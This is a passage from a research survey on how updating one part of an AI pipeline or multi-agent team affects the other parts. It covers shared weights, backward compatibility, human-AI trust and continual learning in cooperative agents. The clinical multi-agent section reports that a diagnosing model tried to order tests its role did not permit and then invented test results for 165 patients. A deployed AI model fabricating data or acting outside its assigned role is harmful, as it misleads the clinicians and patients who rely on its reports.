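| Frustum PointNet, 3D | 33.6 → 32.8 | 43.0 → 43.1 | 44.1 → 46.1 |
| Frustum PointNet, from above | 43.8 → 42.8 | 50.5 → 48.3 | 51.8 → 54.0 |

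Car detection fell by about one point in all four comparisons. Wu and colleagues attribute this to upstream error, since most cars are fairly far away and the new version is worse at a distance. The drops are small and are reported without error margins, but they are consistent across both designs.

The pedestrian results need a different explanation. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity estimates were better, yet Point-RCNN lost about 7 points. The detector had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the researchers suspected that the noisier distant ones made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the better disparity model gave better results in every comparison, so the original detector had failed to use information that was already in the estimates.

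Retraining left Point-RCNN about where it started. Restricting the training data lowered its 3D score with the old disparity model from 34.4 to 30.5, and with the new model it reached 34.2. Frustum PointNet improved overall, from 43.0 to 46.1.

This experiment is close to the ideal test in one respect, because the researchers changed how one component was trained and then measured two others that had different jobs. But the detectors never send anything back to the disparity model, and none of the three components chooses actions over time. The experiment also shows only the harm that remains after the detectors are retrained, which is narrower than harm to frozen teammates. If a developer updated the disparity model without retraining the detectors, the loss could be larger or smaller than the one measured here.

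### Correcting one module in a language-model pipeline

Developers can simulate a repair to a component before making it. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) did this for an automatic image-captioning system by having people make the fixes and measuring how much the whole system improved. They note that errors can grow or disappear as they pass through later components, which makes it hard to tell which component caused a failure.

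Yoon and Kim applied a similar idea to their customer-service system, which handles retail requests from τ-bench. A query rewriter restates the customer's message, a planner works out what the customer wants, a router chooses a software tool, and a response generator writes the reply. Each of these four modules is a separate call to the same language model. A judge model rates how severely each module's output departs from a stronger model's reference answer, from 0 to just under 1. The failure index is the sum of −log(1 − severity) over the modules, so higher is worse. A severity of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the index, and a severity of 0.95 adds 3.0.

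One test for the main source of failure replaces a single module's output with the reference answer and reruns the modules after it. On 500 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the index by 1.02 for the router, 0.82 for the planner, 0.59 for the response generator and 0.36 for the query rewriter. The router also produced the largest drop with the other two models. Each patch used five worked corrections drawn from the module's worst errors, and the patched system was tested on new tasks.

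| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-32B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | 111 | 49 | 111 |
| Failure index before patching | 3.687 | 3.533 | 3.601 |
| Change after patching the router | +0.243 | +0.683 | −0.013 |
| Change after patching the query rewriter | −0.191 | −0.659 | −0.402 |
| Compensator rate at the router | 98.2% | 96.0% | 0% |

Patching the rewriter lowered the index in all three systems, including the two that the router patch made worse. The two patches' effects differ statistically significantly for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, but the improvement from patching the rewriter is not significant for any model after correcting for multiple tests. The Qwen result also comes from fewer tasks and uses corrections collected from GPT-4o-mini's errors.

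Yoon and Kim explain the pattern with their Linguistic Contract hypothesis. Each module adapts implicitly to the usual output of the module before it, errors included, and a correction to the router breaks this fit. A correction to the rewriter mostly changes wording, which they think later modules can absorb. They measure how strong the adaptation is with the compensator rate. They measured the rates before trying any patches, and the systems with high rates were the ones the router patch harmed.

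The results fit less well with co-adaptation than the table suggests. In the scheduling example, A gets better while the team gets worse, but here the router itself got worse. With GPT-4o-mini, its choice of tool matched the reference on 37.8% of tasks before the patch and 33.3% after it. With Qwen, the match rate fell from 44.9% to 24.5%. A simpler explanation is that five examples of extreme mistakes misled the router. This explanation doesn't assume that the response generator had come to depend on the router's errors.

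Other repairs to the router also suggest that the rest of the system did not depend heavily on the router's errors. The index stayed about the same when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, replaced the router and when GPT-5 rewrote the router's instructions. If the rest of the system had relied on the old router's habits, changing the model should have disrupted it too. Supplying the reference answer instead of the router's choice lowered the index by 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini and by 1.8 with Llama. Part of that drop is automatic, because the index includes the router's own error, but a response generator that depended heavily on the router's old mistakes would have offset some of the drop. Yoon and Kim conclude that the harm is specific to patches made of worked corrections.

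The compensator rate also has problems. To calculate it, the researchers give the router perfect input and compare a run in which it produces a new answer with one in which it keeps its old answer. If the new answer lowers the failure index by more than 0.05, the task counts towards the rate. In the main text, they interpret this as a module absorbing noise from earlier ones, but in an appendix they describe it as a module whose output tracks the quality of its input. On the second reading, a rate of 98.2% means that the router nearly always does better with cleaner input, which is almost the opposite of relying on old errors. The rate also doesn't directly measure anything about the response generator, the only module that receives the router's output. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that the rate isn't an independent check on the hypothesis, because it comes from the same interventions as the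 diagnosis. With only three models, a match between rates and harm could easily be a coincidence.

The best candidates for real dependence on errors are tasks where a module given perfect input changed its answer and made the final result worse. This happened with the planner on 40 of 500 tasks and with the router on only 2. In one of the planner cases, a customer wanted to cancel one order and change the address on another. The planner labeled this a modification, but the router still chose the cancellation tool, which was correct. The router clearly tolerated the planner's mistake, but it is harder to tell whether it relied on such mistakes.

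It is also unclear how the modules could have adapted to each other, since they are prompts to one ready-made model and nobody trained them together. Any fit between them would have to come from how the developers wrote the prompts, or from the model's familiarity with its own style. A fair test of the hypothesis would update the router's weights in a team whose members had trained together for thousands of rounds, because they would have had far more opportunity to adapt. Yoon and Kim also measured only the first action in each task. Their work still gives developers a reason for caution, since the module that causes the most failures may not be the best one to patch.

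### The best parts and the worse team

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether choosing the best available model for each step of a diagnosis produces the best system. The study used 2,400 real patients who had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, gallbladder inflammation or diverticulitis. One agent orders examinations and tests, a second labels the laboratory values as high, normal or low, and a third makes the diagnosis.

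Eight language models each did the whole job alone on 1,190 patients, and the best model for each step was chosen for a "best of breed" team. GPT-4o covered the most types of recommended test per test ordered, GPT-4.1 labelled laboratory values most accurately (85.4%), and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest diagnostic accuracy (78.0%). The team was then compared with other systems on another 1,190 patients.

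The assembled team diagnosed 67.7% of those patients correctly, compared with 75.6% for the best single model and 77.4% for the best of the 25 other teams. Picking the best of many teams after the test exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the assembled team beat only 2 of the other teams on diagnosis, even though it beat 20 of them on the measure of efficient testing.

The winning team shows how much the arrangement mattered. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to gather and label the information and GPT-4o to make the diagnosis, roughly reversing the roles these models had in the best-of-breed team. In the best-of-breed team, Gemini made up test results for 165 patients after trying to order tests its role did not allow. In the winning team, GPT-4o made up results for 5 patients. Of the 174 patients whom only the winning team diagnosed correctly, the researchers traced 81 of the best-of-breed team's failures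 to invented results and 63 to insufficient information.

Bedi and colleagues think the diagnosing agent coped badly with information from an unfamiliar partner. This is plausible because Gemini was selected for a score of 78.0% that it earned while choosing its own tests, so the score partly reflected how well it worked with information it had gathered itself. In the team, it had to rely on the tests GPT-4o ordered. They found that GPT-4o stopped too early in 84 cases, so missing information can explain at most about half of the 165 inventions. Unfamiliar formatting may explain some of the others, as it did when Xie and colleagues swapped an agent in a trained team.

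The choice of measure is another likely cause. An agent scores well on gathering information if it covers the recommended types of test with few orders, but across all the systems this score had practically no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). GPT-4o may therefore have been the best at something that didn't help the diagnosis. Wu and colleagues' term for this is upstream error, and it would hurt the team even if no agent had adapted to any other.

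The researchers swapped components without training any of them, so the study cannot show that an update damaged a team that had worked well.

### People who have learned when to trust an AI

The clearest experimental evidence for co-adaptation comes from teams that include a person. A doctor who has used an AI system for a year may have learned that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. In an example from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), an update raises such a system's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors now concern elderly patients. The doctor continues to trust its advice on those patients, where it is now least reliable.

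Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game for paid online workers. In each round, an AI called Marvin classifies an object as defective or not. The worker can accept Marvin's answer, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, or compute the true answer for no gain or loss. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects directly, but they could learn when Marvin makes mistakes, for example on every object that is both blue and square.

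Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through the 150 rounds for all three groups of workers, and only the location of its errors differed. For the first group, the errors stayed in the same region. For the second, the update removed some errors and added none, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For the third, the update introduced new errors where Marvin had been reliable.

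The compatible update improved teams' results. The incompatible update made teams do worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because the workers had to learn a new pattern of errors.

The payments explain why the effect can be so strong. A worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails accepts 80% of its answers and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. The update can raise this to 3.4 cents at most. But if all the new errors fall on objects where the worker has learned to trust Marvin, and the worker's habits don't change, then 65% of the objects earn 4 cents, 15% cost 16 cents, and the average drops to 0.2 cents. The worker can therefore gain at most 0.2 cents per object, but could lose 3 cents per object until the new pattern becomes clear.

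This design isolates the fit between partners better than most studies of AI teams because it holds the gain in accuracy constant and leaves the partner unchanged. However, the partner is human and can notice losses and adjust within the session, while a frozen policy would keep making the same mistake. The heavy penalty for errors also makes the harm larger than a lighter penalty would.

Ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every classifier, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Srivastava and colleagues found new errors even between simple credit-risk models trained on identical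 records with different random seeds. The models averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second model in each pair got wrong about 5.5% of the cases the first had got right. Some new errors after a targeted update may therefore come from retraining itself.

Developers can train for compatibility by adding an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c\,D$$

L is the ordinary training loss, D is the penalty for new errors, and λ_c sets the weight of that penalty. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty often improved compatibility with little drop in accuracy, while a high one could reduce accuracy considerably. Martinez, Gal and colleagues improved this trade-off by around 20% on average in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) by giving more weight to the cases that a particular user tends to see.

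This penalty protects a partner that relies on correct answers, as the doctor does. It would not protect B in the scheduling example, because A's old estimates were never correct, so no change to them counts as a new error. Bansal and colleagues also considered a version that makes the new model imitate the old one's outputs, right or wrong. That version would protect B, but only by keeping A's old mistakes, which they saw as a drawback. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a second score, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, partly because later components may have learned to suppress the old errors but not new ones.

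### When a provider updates the model

Many developers build agents on models that another company controls. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build software-engineering agents, and surveyed 80 more. Interviewees reported that an agent could get better or worse after the provider updated the model, even though they had not changed their own code, prompts or tools. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything".

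The interviewees describe a mechanism similar to B's habit of subtracting 10. To make up for a weak model, developers add rules, fallback procedures and fixed workflows. These become unnecessary when the model improves, and can then hold it back. One interviewee called them shackles, and another said that "today's design pattern may be tomorrow's anti-pattern". Updates also changed which model was best for each task. A team might give a job to a small model that did it well, then have to switch a few days later because an updated general model did it better.

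Lyu and colleagues recommend separating the parts of an agent that will remain useful with any model, such as managing what it keeps in its context, from those that only compensate for a current weakness. About 68% of survey respondents rated this practice as effective. Telling these parts apart requires a reliable way to measure an update's effect, and interviewees often lacked one. One pointed out that the same agent, with the same model and software, can score differently on two runs, so a drop after a provider's update may be hard to distinguish from chance.

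## How weights shared between roles carry a change from one role to another

In a team with a shared policy, every role uses the same weights, so training the planner also changes the worker. This happens even if the worker gets the same plans as before and never relied on the planner's errors. Similarly, when a provider updates a model, every agent built on it changes.

Designers share weights to save memory and pool experience. Two cooks with a shared policy both learn from every soup either one delivers. An early paper, *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), reported better scores with less memory and time for teams of interchangeable agents. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) agree that sharing shortens training, but they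 found that the value of sharing indiscriminately among all agents depends heavily on the environment. They proposed grouping agents by their abilities and goals and sharing weights only within each group.

With language models, saving memory is a weaker reason to share weights between roles, because each role can have its own low-rank adapter on a common base model. The main remaining reason is to pool the roles' experience.

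### How one role's gradient moves another role

Let θ be the shared weights, and let L_A and L_B be the training losses of a planner and a worker, where lower is better. The gradients g_A and g_B are the directions in which each loss rises fastest. A training step for the planner moves the weights a small distance η against g_A, which changes the worker's loss by about

$$L_B(\theta-\eta g_A)-L_B(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,(g_A\cdot g_B)$$

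If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the worker improves without any training of its own. If they conflict, the dot product is negative and the worker gets worse.

Suppose the planner and worker share only two weights, with gradients g_A = (3, 1) for the planner and g_B = (−1, 2) for the worker, and a learning rate of η = 0.1. Training the planner alone lowers its loss by about 1.0 and raises the worker's by about 0.1. If both roles train together, the step follows the sum of their gradients, so the planner's loss falls by about 0.9 and the worker's by about 0.4. The worker's gradient more than offsets the harm from the planner's. A targeted update leaves out the worker's gradient, so experiments that train all the roles together can understate the risk of such an update.

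### What a role label can fix

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which sharing a policy makes good teamwork impossible. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the others' choices. The team earns 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1.

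Agents with identical policies all choose 0 with the same probability p, so their expected reward is

$$J(p)=2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}$$

This is highest at p = ½, where every agent tosses a fair coin and the team earns 2/2ⁿ. That is 50% of the best return for two agents, 12.5% for four and 0.8% for eight.

The limit disappears if each agent's input includes its identity. A single network can then learn to output 0 for agents 1 and 2, and to output 1 for agents 3 and 4. Terry, Grammel and colleagues proved that these identity labels allow a shared policy to converge to optimal behaviour in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Language-model teams usually have such labels, because the planner and the worker receive different instructions.

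A label lets one network represent different roles, but the roles still learn through the same weights. *HyperMARL* (2024) argues that feeding the label into the network alongside the observations, the usual method, makes interference between the agents' gradients considerably worse. It instead proposes a second network that generates separate weights for each agent from the label.

Kuba and colleagues also compared shared and separate weights in simulated robots, where each agent controls part of the body. Their method learned worse policies with shared weights, and the gap was larger with six agents than with two. But they point out that methods with shared weights win every game on most maps of a standard StarCraft benchmark, even some where the agents are of different types. The coin-tossing example is therefore a worst case, and many tasks don't require agents to differ in that way.

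Agents with separate weights can still interfere with each other. In another of Kuba and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose a number, and the team's reward is the product of the two. Their average choices are −0.25 and 0.25, and a KL limit lets each average move by up to 1. Either agent could raise the expected reward from −0.06 to 0.19 by moving alone. If both make those moves at once, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If the second agent instead responds to the first one's new policy, it raises its own average to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

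### When every agent learns from everyone's random actions

Reinforcement learning agents explore by sometimes acting at random to find out what happens. When agents share a policy, one agent's random actions can affect what all of them learn. Weng and Lee (2026) studied this in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid whose edges wrap around.

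At each time step, every agent chooses to cooperate or defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. When only one of a pair cooperates, the defector gets 1 + D and the cooperator gets −D. Defecting therefore always gives an agent D more in that round, although both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent's reward is the average from its own four games, so the agents aren't a cooperative team in the strict sense.

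All 900 agents use one small network, which estimates the value of each action from five inputs: the agent's own last action and those of its neighbours. They also learn from a common store of recent experience. A temperature setting that controls exploration falls over 95,000 training steps, making the agents' choices less random. Weng and Lee then measure cooperation for 5,000 steps without further learning and average the results over 30 random seeds.

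The collapse threshold, the largest D between 0.10 and 0.40 at which the agents still cooperated more than 55% of the time, fell steadily as exploration increased. The gap between the network's values for cooperating and defecting also shrank towards zero, while the values themselves stayed within a normal range. Training had therefore settled on a policy that barely distinguished the two actions.

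Limited network capacity is unlikely to explain the decline, although Weng and Lee argue that one network of fixed capacity can't accommodate conflicting signals from so many agents. Five yes-or-no inputs allow only 32 situations, and a network with 96 hidden units can store any pair of values for each. In their own tests, larger networks raised cooperation when exploration was low but did not prevent the decline.

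Missing information is a better explanation. Four cooperating neighbours may indicate stable cooperation at one stage of training and chance at another, and the network's inputs don't distinguish the two. When Weng and Lee added the current temperature and the progress of training to those inputs, cooperation held steady or rose slightly as exploration increased. Either input alone helped only at some levels of exploration.

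The evidence that sharing itself causes the collapse is weaker. Weng and Lee split the agents into ten random groups, each with its own network, and found that the threshold partly recovered at high exploration. But the groups cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to lower the criterion from 55% to 15% to find a threshold.

They also argue that incentives can't explain the collapse, because cooperation fell even when D stayed the same. But exploration can change incentives too. If neighbours act more randomly, cooperating now does less to encourage them to cooperate later, while defecting still raises the immediate payoff by D, so defection may have been a reasonable response.

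The decline persisted on larger grids and with different optimisers, loss functions, discounts and sizes of the experience store. A test meant to rule out random choices during evaluation is harder to interpret, because Weng and Lee describe it as setting the temperature to 1, which by their formula makes choices more random than the usual 0.1 does.

### Shared and separate adapters in language-model teams

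Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, made the most detailed comparison of shared and isolated policies in language-model teams. They trained three kinds of team:

- In Eval-Opt, a generator answers a problem and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism. The generator gets up to three attempts at a mathematics problem and two at a coding problem.
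- In Voting, three voters answer independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- In Orch-Workers, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

Zeng and colleagues trained each team on mathematics and on code, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A shared policy had one low-rank adapter for all roles. Isolated policies had a separate adapter for each type of role, so the three voters shared one. They trained each of the 36 combinations of team, task, model size and policy type only once, so they can't tell how much another random seed would change any result.

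The team attempts each training problem eight times. All roles receive a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a voter can be rewarded even when its own answer was wrong. Training then favours attempts that scored above the average for that problem.

The table gives the mathematics results on 1,412 test problems from the best checkpoint in the first 300 training steps. Zeng and colleagues treat differences of less than about two points as ties.

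| Team and model size | Untrained (%) | Shared policy (%) | Isolated policies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-Opt, 0.6B | 11.3 | 29.5 | 39.5 |
| Eval-Opt, 1.7B | 28.7 | 50.5 | 57.6 |
| Eval-Opt, 4B | 48.2 | 65.8 | 75.2 |
| Voting, 0.6B | 11.7 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Voting, 1.7B | 31.2 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Voting, 4B | 53.0 | 59.4 | 68.1 |
| Orch-Workers, 0.6B | 13.0 | 31.6 | 36.0 |
| Orch-Workers, 1.7B | 32.1 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
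| Orch-Workers, 4B | 54.8 | 69.6 | 67.9 |

Shared and isolated policies both improved every team, but isolated policies reached a clearly higher peak in seven of the nine pairs. The results on code were closer. After similar amounts of training, isolated policies had a clear lead only in the two smaller Eval-Opt teams. The 4B Eval-Opt team peaked 7.8 points higher on code with a shared policy, although its isolated run ended earlier.

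### Why roles with short answers dominate the gradient

The roles in these teams write very different amounts. In the 1.7B Voting team on mathematics, the aggregator's outputs averaged 163 tokens and the voters' averaged 2,241. The training method averages the loss over the tokens of each output before it averages over outputs:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{o=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_o}\sum_{t=1}^{T_o}\ell_{o,t}$$

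Here N is the number of outputs, T_o is the length of output o, and ℓ is the loss on one token. Every output gets the same total weight, so a token from the aggregator counts about 14 times as much as one from a voter.

When each output has equal weight, the aggregator can contribute more than a quarter of the gradient, even though it writes only one of the four outputs. Gradients from different tokens partly cancel when they are averaged, and a longer output has more tokens to cancel. If the gradients' directions were unrelated, the size of their average over T tokens would shrink in proportion to 1/√T. With the lengths above, the aggregator's share would then be about 68%.

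Zeng and colleagues measured the actual shares at several checkpoints. They divided the size (norm) of each role's gradient over one training step by the sum of these sizes for all roles. In the table, the even share is the role's fraction of all calls to the model.

| Team with a shared policy | Short-answer role | Its gradient share (%) | Even share (%) | Mean tokens, short-answer role and solvers |
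|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 0.6B, mathematics | Aggregator | 54–78 | 25 | 465 and 2,675 |
| Voting, 1.7B, mathematics | Aggregator | 76–90 | 25 | 163 and 2,241 |
| Voting, 4B, mathematics | Aggregator | 91–96 | 25 | 289 and 1,795 |
| Eval-Opt, 1.7B, mathematics | Evaluator | 79–95 | 50 | 1,080 and 3,331 |
| Orch-Workers, 4B, mathematics | Synthesizer | 30–76 | 20 | 1,021 and 3,200 |
| Voting, 1.7B, code | Aggregator | 15–33 | 25 | 832 and 875 |
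| Eval-Opt, 0.6B, code | Evaluator | 52–62 | 50 | 873 and 1,300 |

The shares are close to even on code, where the roles write similar amounts. Averaging the loss over all tokens together also lowered the short-answer role's share on mathematics to about even or below. But length can't fully explain the shares, because the 4B aggregator had a larger share than the 1.7B one even though its outputs were closer in length to the voters'.

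The aggregator's gradient was just as dominant with isolated policies, at 78–89% of the total in the 1.7B Voting team, but it updated only the aggregator's own adapter. The optimiser, AdamW, also rescales each adapter's gradients by their recent size, so the voters' adapter could take full-sized steps even though its gradients were small. With a shared adapter, AdamW rescales the combined gradient, and the voters have little influence on its direction.

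As a result, the solving roles (the voters, workers and generators) learned slowly. After 150 training steps, the 1.7B Voting team had reached 39.2% on mathematics with a shared policy and 50.2% with isolated ones. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the shared adapter moved farther per training step than any of the isolated adapters, so the slow learning wasn't due to small updates.

Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying each output's loss by the average length of its role's outputs, which shifted the shared gradient towards the voters. The shared policy then took 136 steps instead of 281 to make 90% of the gain common to both runs. It peaked at 49.2%, close to the isolated policies' 50.9%. The change closed 56% of the early gap in accuracy between the shared and isolated voters, and 43% of the gap at the peak. The voters' share of the gradient therefore seems to explain about half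 of their disadvantage in this team.

### Why isolated policies can decline after their peak

By step 300, the reweighted team had fallen from 49.2% to 34.7%, not far above the untrained team's 31.2%. The isolated policies had also declined, from 50.9% to 40.7%, while the ordinary shared policy had reached 46.5% and was still improving. Which arrangement looks better therefore depends on when training stops.

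Most of the isolated teams that declined had a parallel role, in which several agents do the same job and share an adapter. The optimiser updates an adapter once for every 512 outputs. In each training step, the aggregator produces 512 outputs and the three voters together produce 1,536, so the aggregator's adapter gets one update and the voters' adapter gets three.

In the 1.7B Voting team, the entropy of the voters' word choices, a measure of randomness, rose to 12 times its early level, and their outputs changed about 11 times as much between checkpoints as they had early on. Between steps 130 and 300, the share of voter answers cut off at the length limit rose from 21.5% to 46.6%, and the voters' own accuracy fell from 39.3% to 32.4%. The aggregator did not cause the decline, since the share of problems where at least one voter was right but the final answer was wrong fell from 10.6%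 to 6.4%.

Further runs with the same model size and mathematics problems changed one or more parts of the training:

| Training | Peak accuracy, % (step) | Last accuracy, % (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated policies | 50.9 (190) | 40.7 (300) |
| Isolated, each voter rewarded for its own answer | 56.0 (190) | 47.7 (275) |
| One role alone, three updates per step | 50.2 (170) | 42.8 (300) |
| Isolated, one voter update per step | 60.9 (470) | 58.9 (500) |
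| Shared policy | 48.6 (400) | 47.7 (450) |
| Shared policy, reweighted by length | 49.2 (190) | 34.7 (300) |

A single role trained without any teammates also declined, so the problem requires neither teamwork nor a common reward. Combining the voters' three updates into one delayed the decline and gave the highest accuracy of any run. But this run ended after 500 updates to the voters' adapter, and the original run didn't peak until 570, so accuracy could still decline with more training.

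The number of updates doesn't fully explain the decline either, since the ordinary shared adapter received 1,800 updates without a clear decline, probably because the voters had so little influence on those updates. The aggregator's large share of the gradient slowed the voters' learning, but it may also have kept them from drifting. The 1.7B Eval-Opt team also declined with isolated policies, from 57.6% to about 54%, although it has no parallel role.

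### Training one skill and using it in every role

These experiments, like Weng and Lee's, train the whole team at once, so they show that shared weights can carry a change from one role to another, but not how much damage a narrow update does. Zeng and colleagues came closer to a narrow update in one of their baselines, where they trained a single model to solve problems alone, then used its adapter in every role of an otherwise untrained team. The aggregator, for example, got new weights from training that never included aggregation.

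This raised the team's accuracy in all 18 combinations of team, model size and task. On mathematics, the 4B Voting team improved from 53.0% to 71.0%, compared with 59.4% when all its roles trained together with a shared policy. Sharing weights can therefore be an effective way to spread a useful skill through a team.

The aggregator may be weaker even though the total score is higher. A majority vote, which takes the voters' most common answer, provides a baseline for judging it. The table shows how many points the Voting team scored above or below that baseline on mathematics.

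| Model size | Untrained team | Adapter trained only on solving | All roles trained with a shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −1.5 | −4.8 | −0.1 |
| 1.7B | −2.4 | −7.6 | +0.4 |
| 4B | +0.3 | −3.0 | +1.2 |

After training on solving alone, the aggregator fell further behind the majority vote at every model size. Training all the roles together closed the gap. We would expect this from the gradient calculation if solving and aggregating pull the weights in somewhat different directions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the majority votes in the middle column come from separate samples and each model was trained only once. At 0.6B, the gap also grew mostly because the team became more accurate, since the aggregator lost a little over a tenth of the correct majority votes both before and after training on solving alone.

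Including a role in training doesn't always protect its skills. In the 4B Eval-Opt team on mathematics, the untrained evaluator accepted 79% of correct, complete first answers. Training with isolated policies raised this to 99%. With a shared policy, the rate was 43% at the last checkpoint examined, even though the team's accuracy had risen from about 48% to 66%. The evaluator's acceptance rate was unstable, at 66% five training steps earlier, and smaller teams with shared policies showed no such loss. The reward did little to discourage false rejections because they rarely made the team's final answer wrong; only 14 of 839 correct first answers ended up wrong.

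## What teams lose when they are trained on a new skill, task or partner

Researchers can find out what a competent team loses by training it on something new and then retesting its old abilities. They do this in continual learning, the study of systems that learn tasks one after another, usually without access to the earlier ones. For a team, a new partner can act as a new task. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) describes even ordinary multi-agent training as continual learning, because each agent's peers keep changing.

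The following experiments come closer to the ideal test than most of those in earlier sections. They use simulated bodies and simple games rather than language models. Most update every agent at once, but in some only one agent learns while its partners stay fixed.

### Adding skills to a team that carries tables

Cao and colleagues first trained simulated characters to walk to a table, lift it, carry it 3 to 10 metres and put it down within 10 cm of a target, without any character falling. The trained policy succeeded in 96.7% of attempts with two characters and 94.5% with four.

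The researchers then added three skills separately: carrying a box, carrying a table along five waypoints and carrying a table down four steps. Each skill brings new observations, such as the position of the next waypoint. A small network called a tokenizer converts these into inputs that the policy can use. They compared four ways of training each skill:

- Full fine-tuning changes all of the policy's weights.
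- An ungated low-rank adapter changes the policy for every agent, on old and new tasks alike.
- Tokenizer-only training leaves the policy frozen and trains just the new tokenizer.
- A gated low-rank adapter changes the policy only for agents that are using the new skill.

With the gated adapter, each weight matrix W in the policy acts on its input x according to

$$Wx \;\rightarrow\; Wx + g_i\,B_sA_s\,x$$

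B_s and A_s are the two thin matrices of the adapter for skill s. The gate g_i is 1 if agent i is using the skill and 0 if it is not. When the gate is 0, the added term disappears and the policy ignores the inputs from the new tokenizer. Because training never changed W, the agent then computes exactly what it computed before the skill was added.

Cao and colleagues scored each method by the harmonic mean of the policy's success rate on the new skill, a, and the same policy's success rate on the original table task, b. The harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), is low if either rate is low.

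| Training method | Box (%) | Waypoints (%) | Stairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 83.9 | 78.5 |
| Ungated adapter | 0.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| Tokenizer only | 0.0 | 83.4 | 76.4 |
| Gated adapter | 88.6 | 92.2 | 88.5 |

The gated adapter did best on all three skills. But a harmonic mean can be equally low whether a team forgot the table or never learned the new skill, and Cao and colleagues don't report the two rates separately. The first three methods score almost the same on waypoints, possibly for quite different reasons.

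The rates can be estimated, with some assumptions, because two of the methods don't change performance on the table task. The gated adapter switches off for that task, and tokenizer-only training never changes the policy. If the researchers retested the same teams as before, the table success rate for both would be about 95.6%, the average for two and four characters. The harmonic means then imply that the gated team followed waypoints successfully 89% of the time and the tokenizer-only team 74%. Tokenizer-only training therefore preserved the table skill but was less effective at teaching waypoint following. It also failed completely on the box, which the characters have to support with both arms instead of gripping by the rim.

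The ungated adapter probably had the opposite problem, which was that it got worse at the table task. If every character used the new skill during training, the gated and ungated adapters had the same training and should be about equally good at that skill. The ungated adapter's lower scores must then come from the table task. On this assumption, success with the table fell from about 96% to 79% after waypoint training, 73% after stair training and zero after box training. These would be large losses, given that two of the three new skills still involved carrying a table.

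The results for full fine-tuning are harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the new skills better or worse than an adapter would. With a harmonic mean of 83.9% on waypoint following, its table success rate must have been at least 72%, even if it followed waypoints perfectly, so it lost at most about 23 points. On the box, it either forgot the table entirely or never learned the new skill. Cao and colleagues say that ungated updates interfere with the original task, so forgetting is the more likely explanation.

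The gate works because it removes the change whenever the old task comes up. A developer could get the same protection by detaching an ordinary adapter before the table task, so the comparison with the ungated adapter mainly shows the harm done by leaving one attached. Something outside the policy also has to decide which agent needs which skill. Each skill needs its own tokenizer and adapter, and nothing the team learns from the new skill can improve its performance on the old task.

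The guarantee also covers an agent's policy but not the team's result. If one character's gate is open and its partner's is closed, the partner still responds to each situation as before, but the first character may put it in unfamiliar situations. The reported scores don't cover this case because they come from teams doing either the new skill or the old task.

### Learning one kitchen after another

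Tomilin and colleagues tested how well old abilities last over a much longer series of tasks. In their benchmark, MEAL, two cooks learn a series of randomly generated Overcooked kitchens, usually 20, with 100 million steps of training in each. The easiest kitchens (level 1) are six or seven squares on a side, and one cook can often do the whole job. The hardest (level 3) are ten or eleven squares on a side, and walls often force the cooks to pass ingredients across counters.

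A score of 1 means that the team delivers soup as fast as one cook could by working alone along the shortest routes. Higher scores require two cooks to work in parallel. To measure forgetting, the researchers compare a team's later score in a kitchen with its score when training there ended:

$$\text{drop}=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{later score}}{\text{score when training ended}}\right)$$

They average this drop over kitchens and over time, giving more weight to losses that happen soon after the team leaves a kitchen. A forgetting score of 0.7 means the team lost roughly 70% of what it could do.

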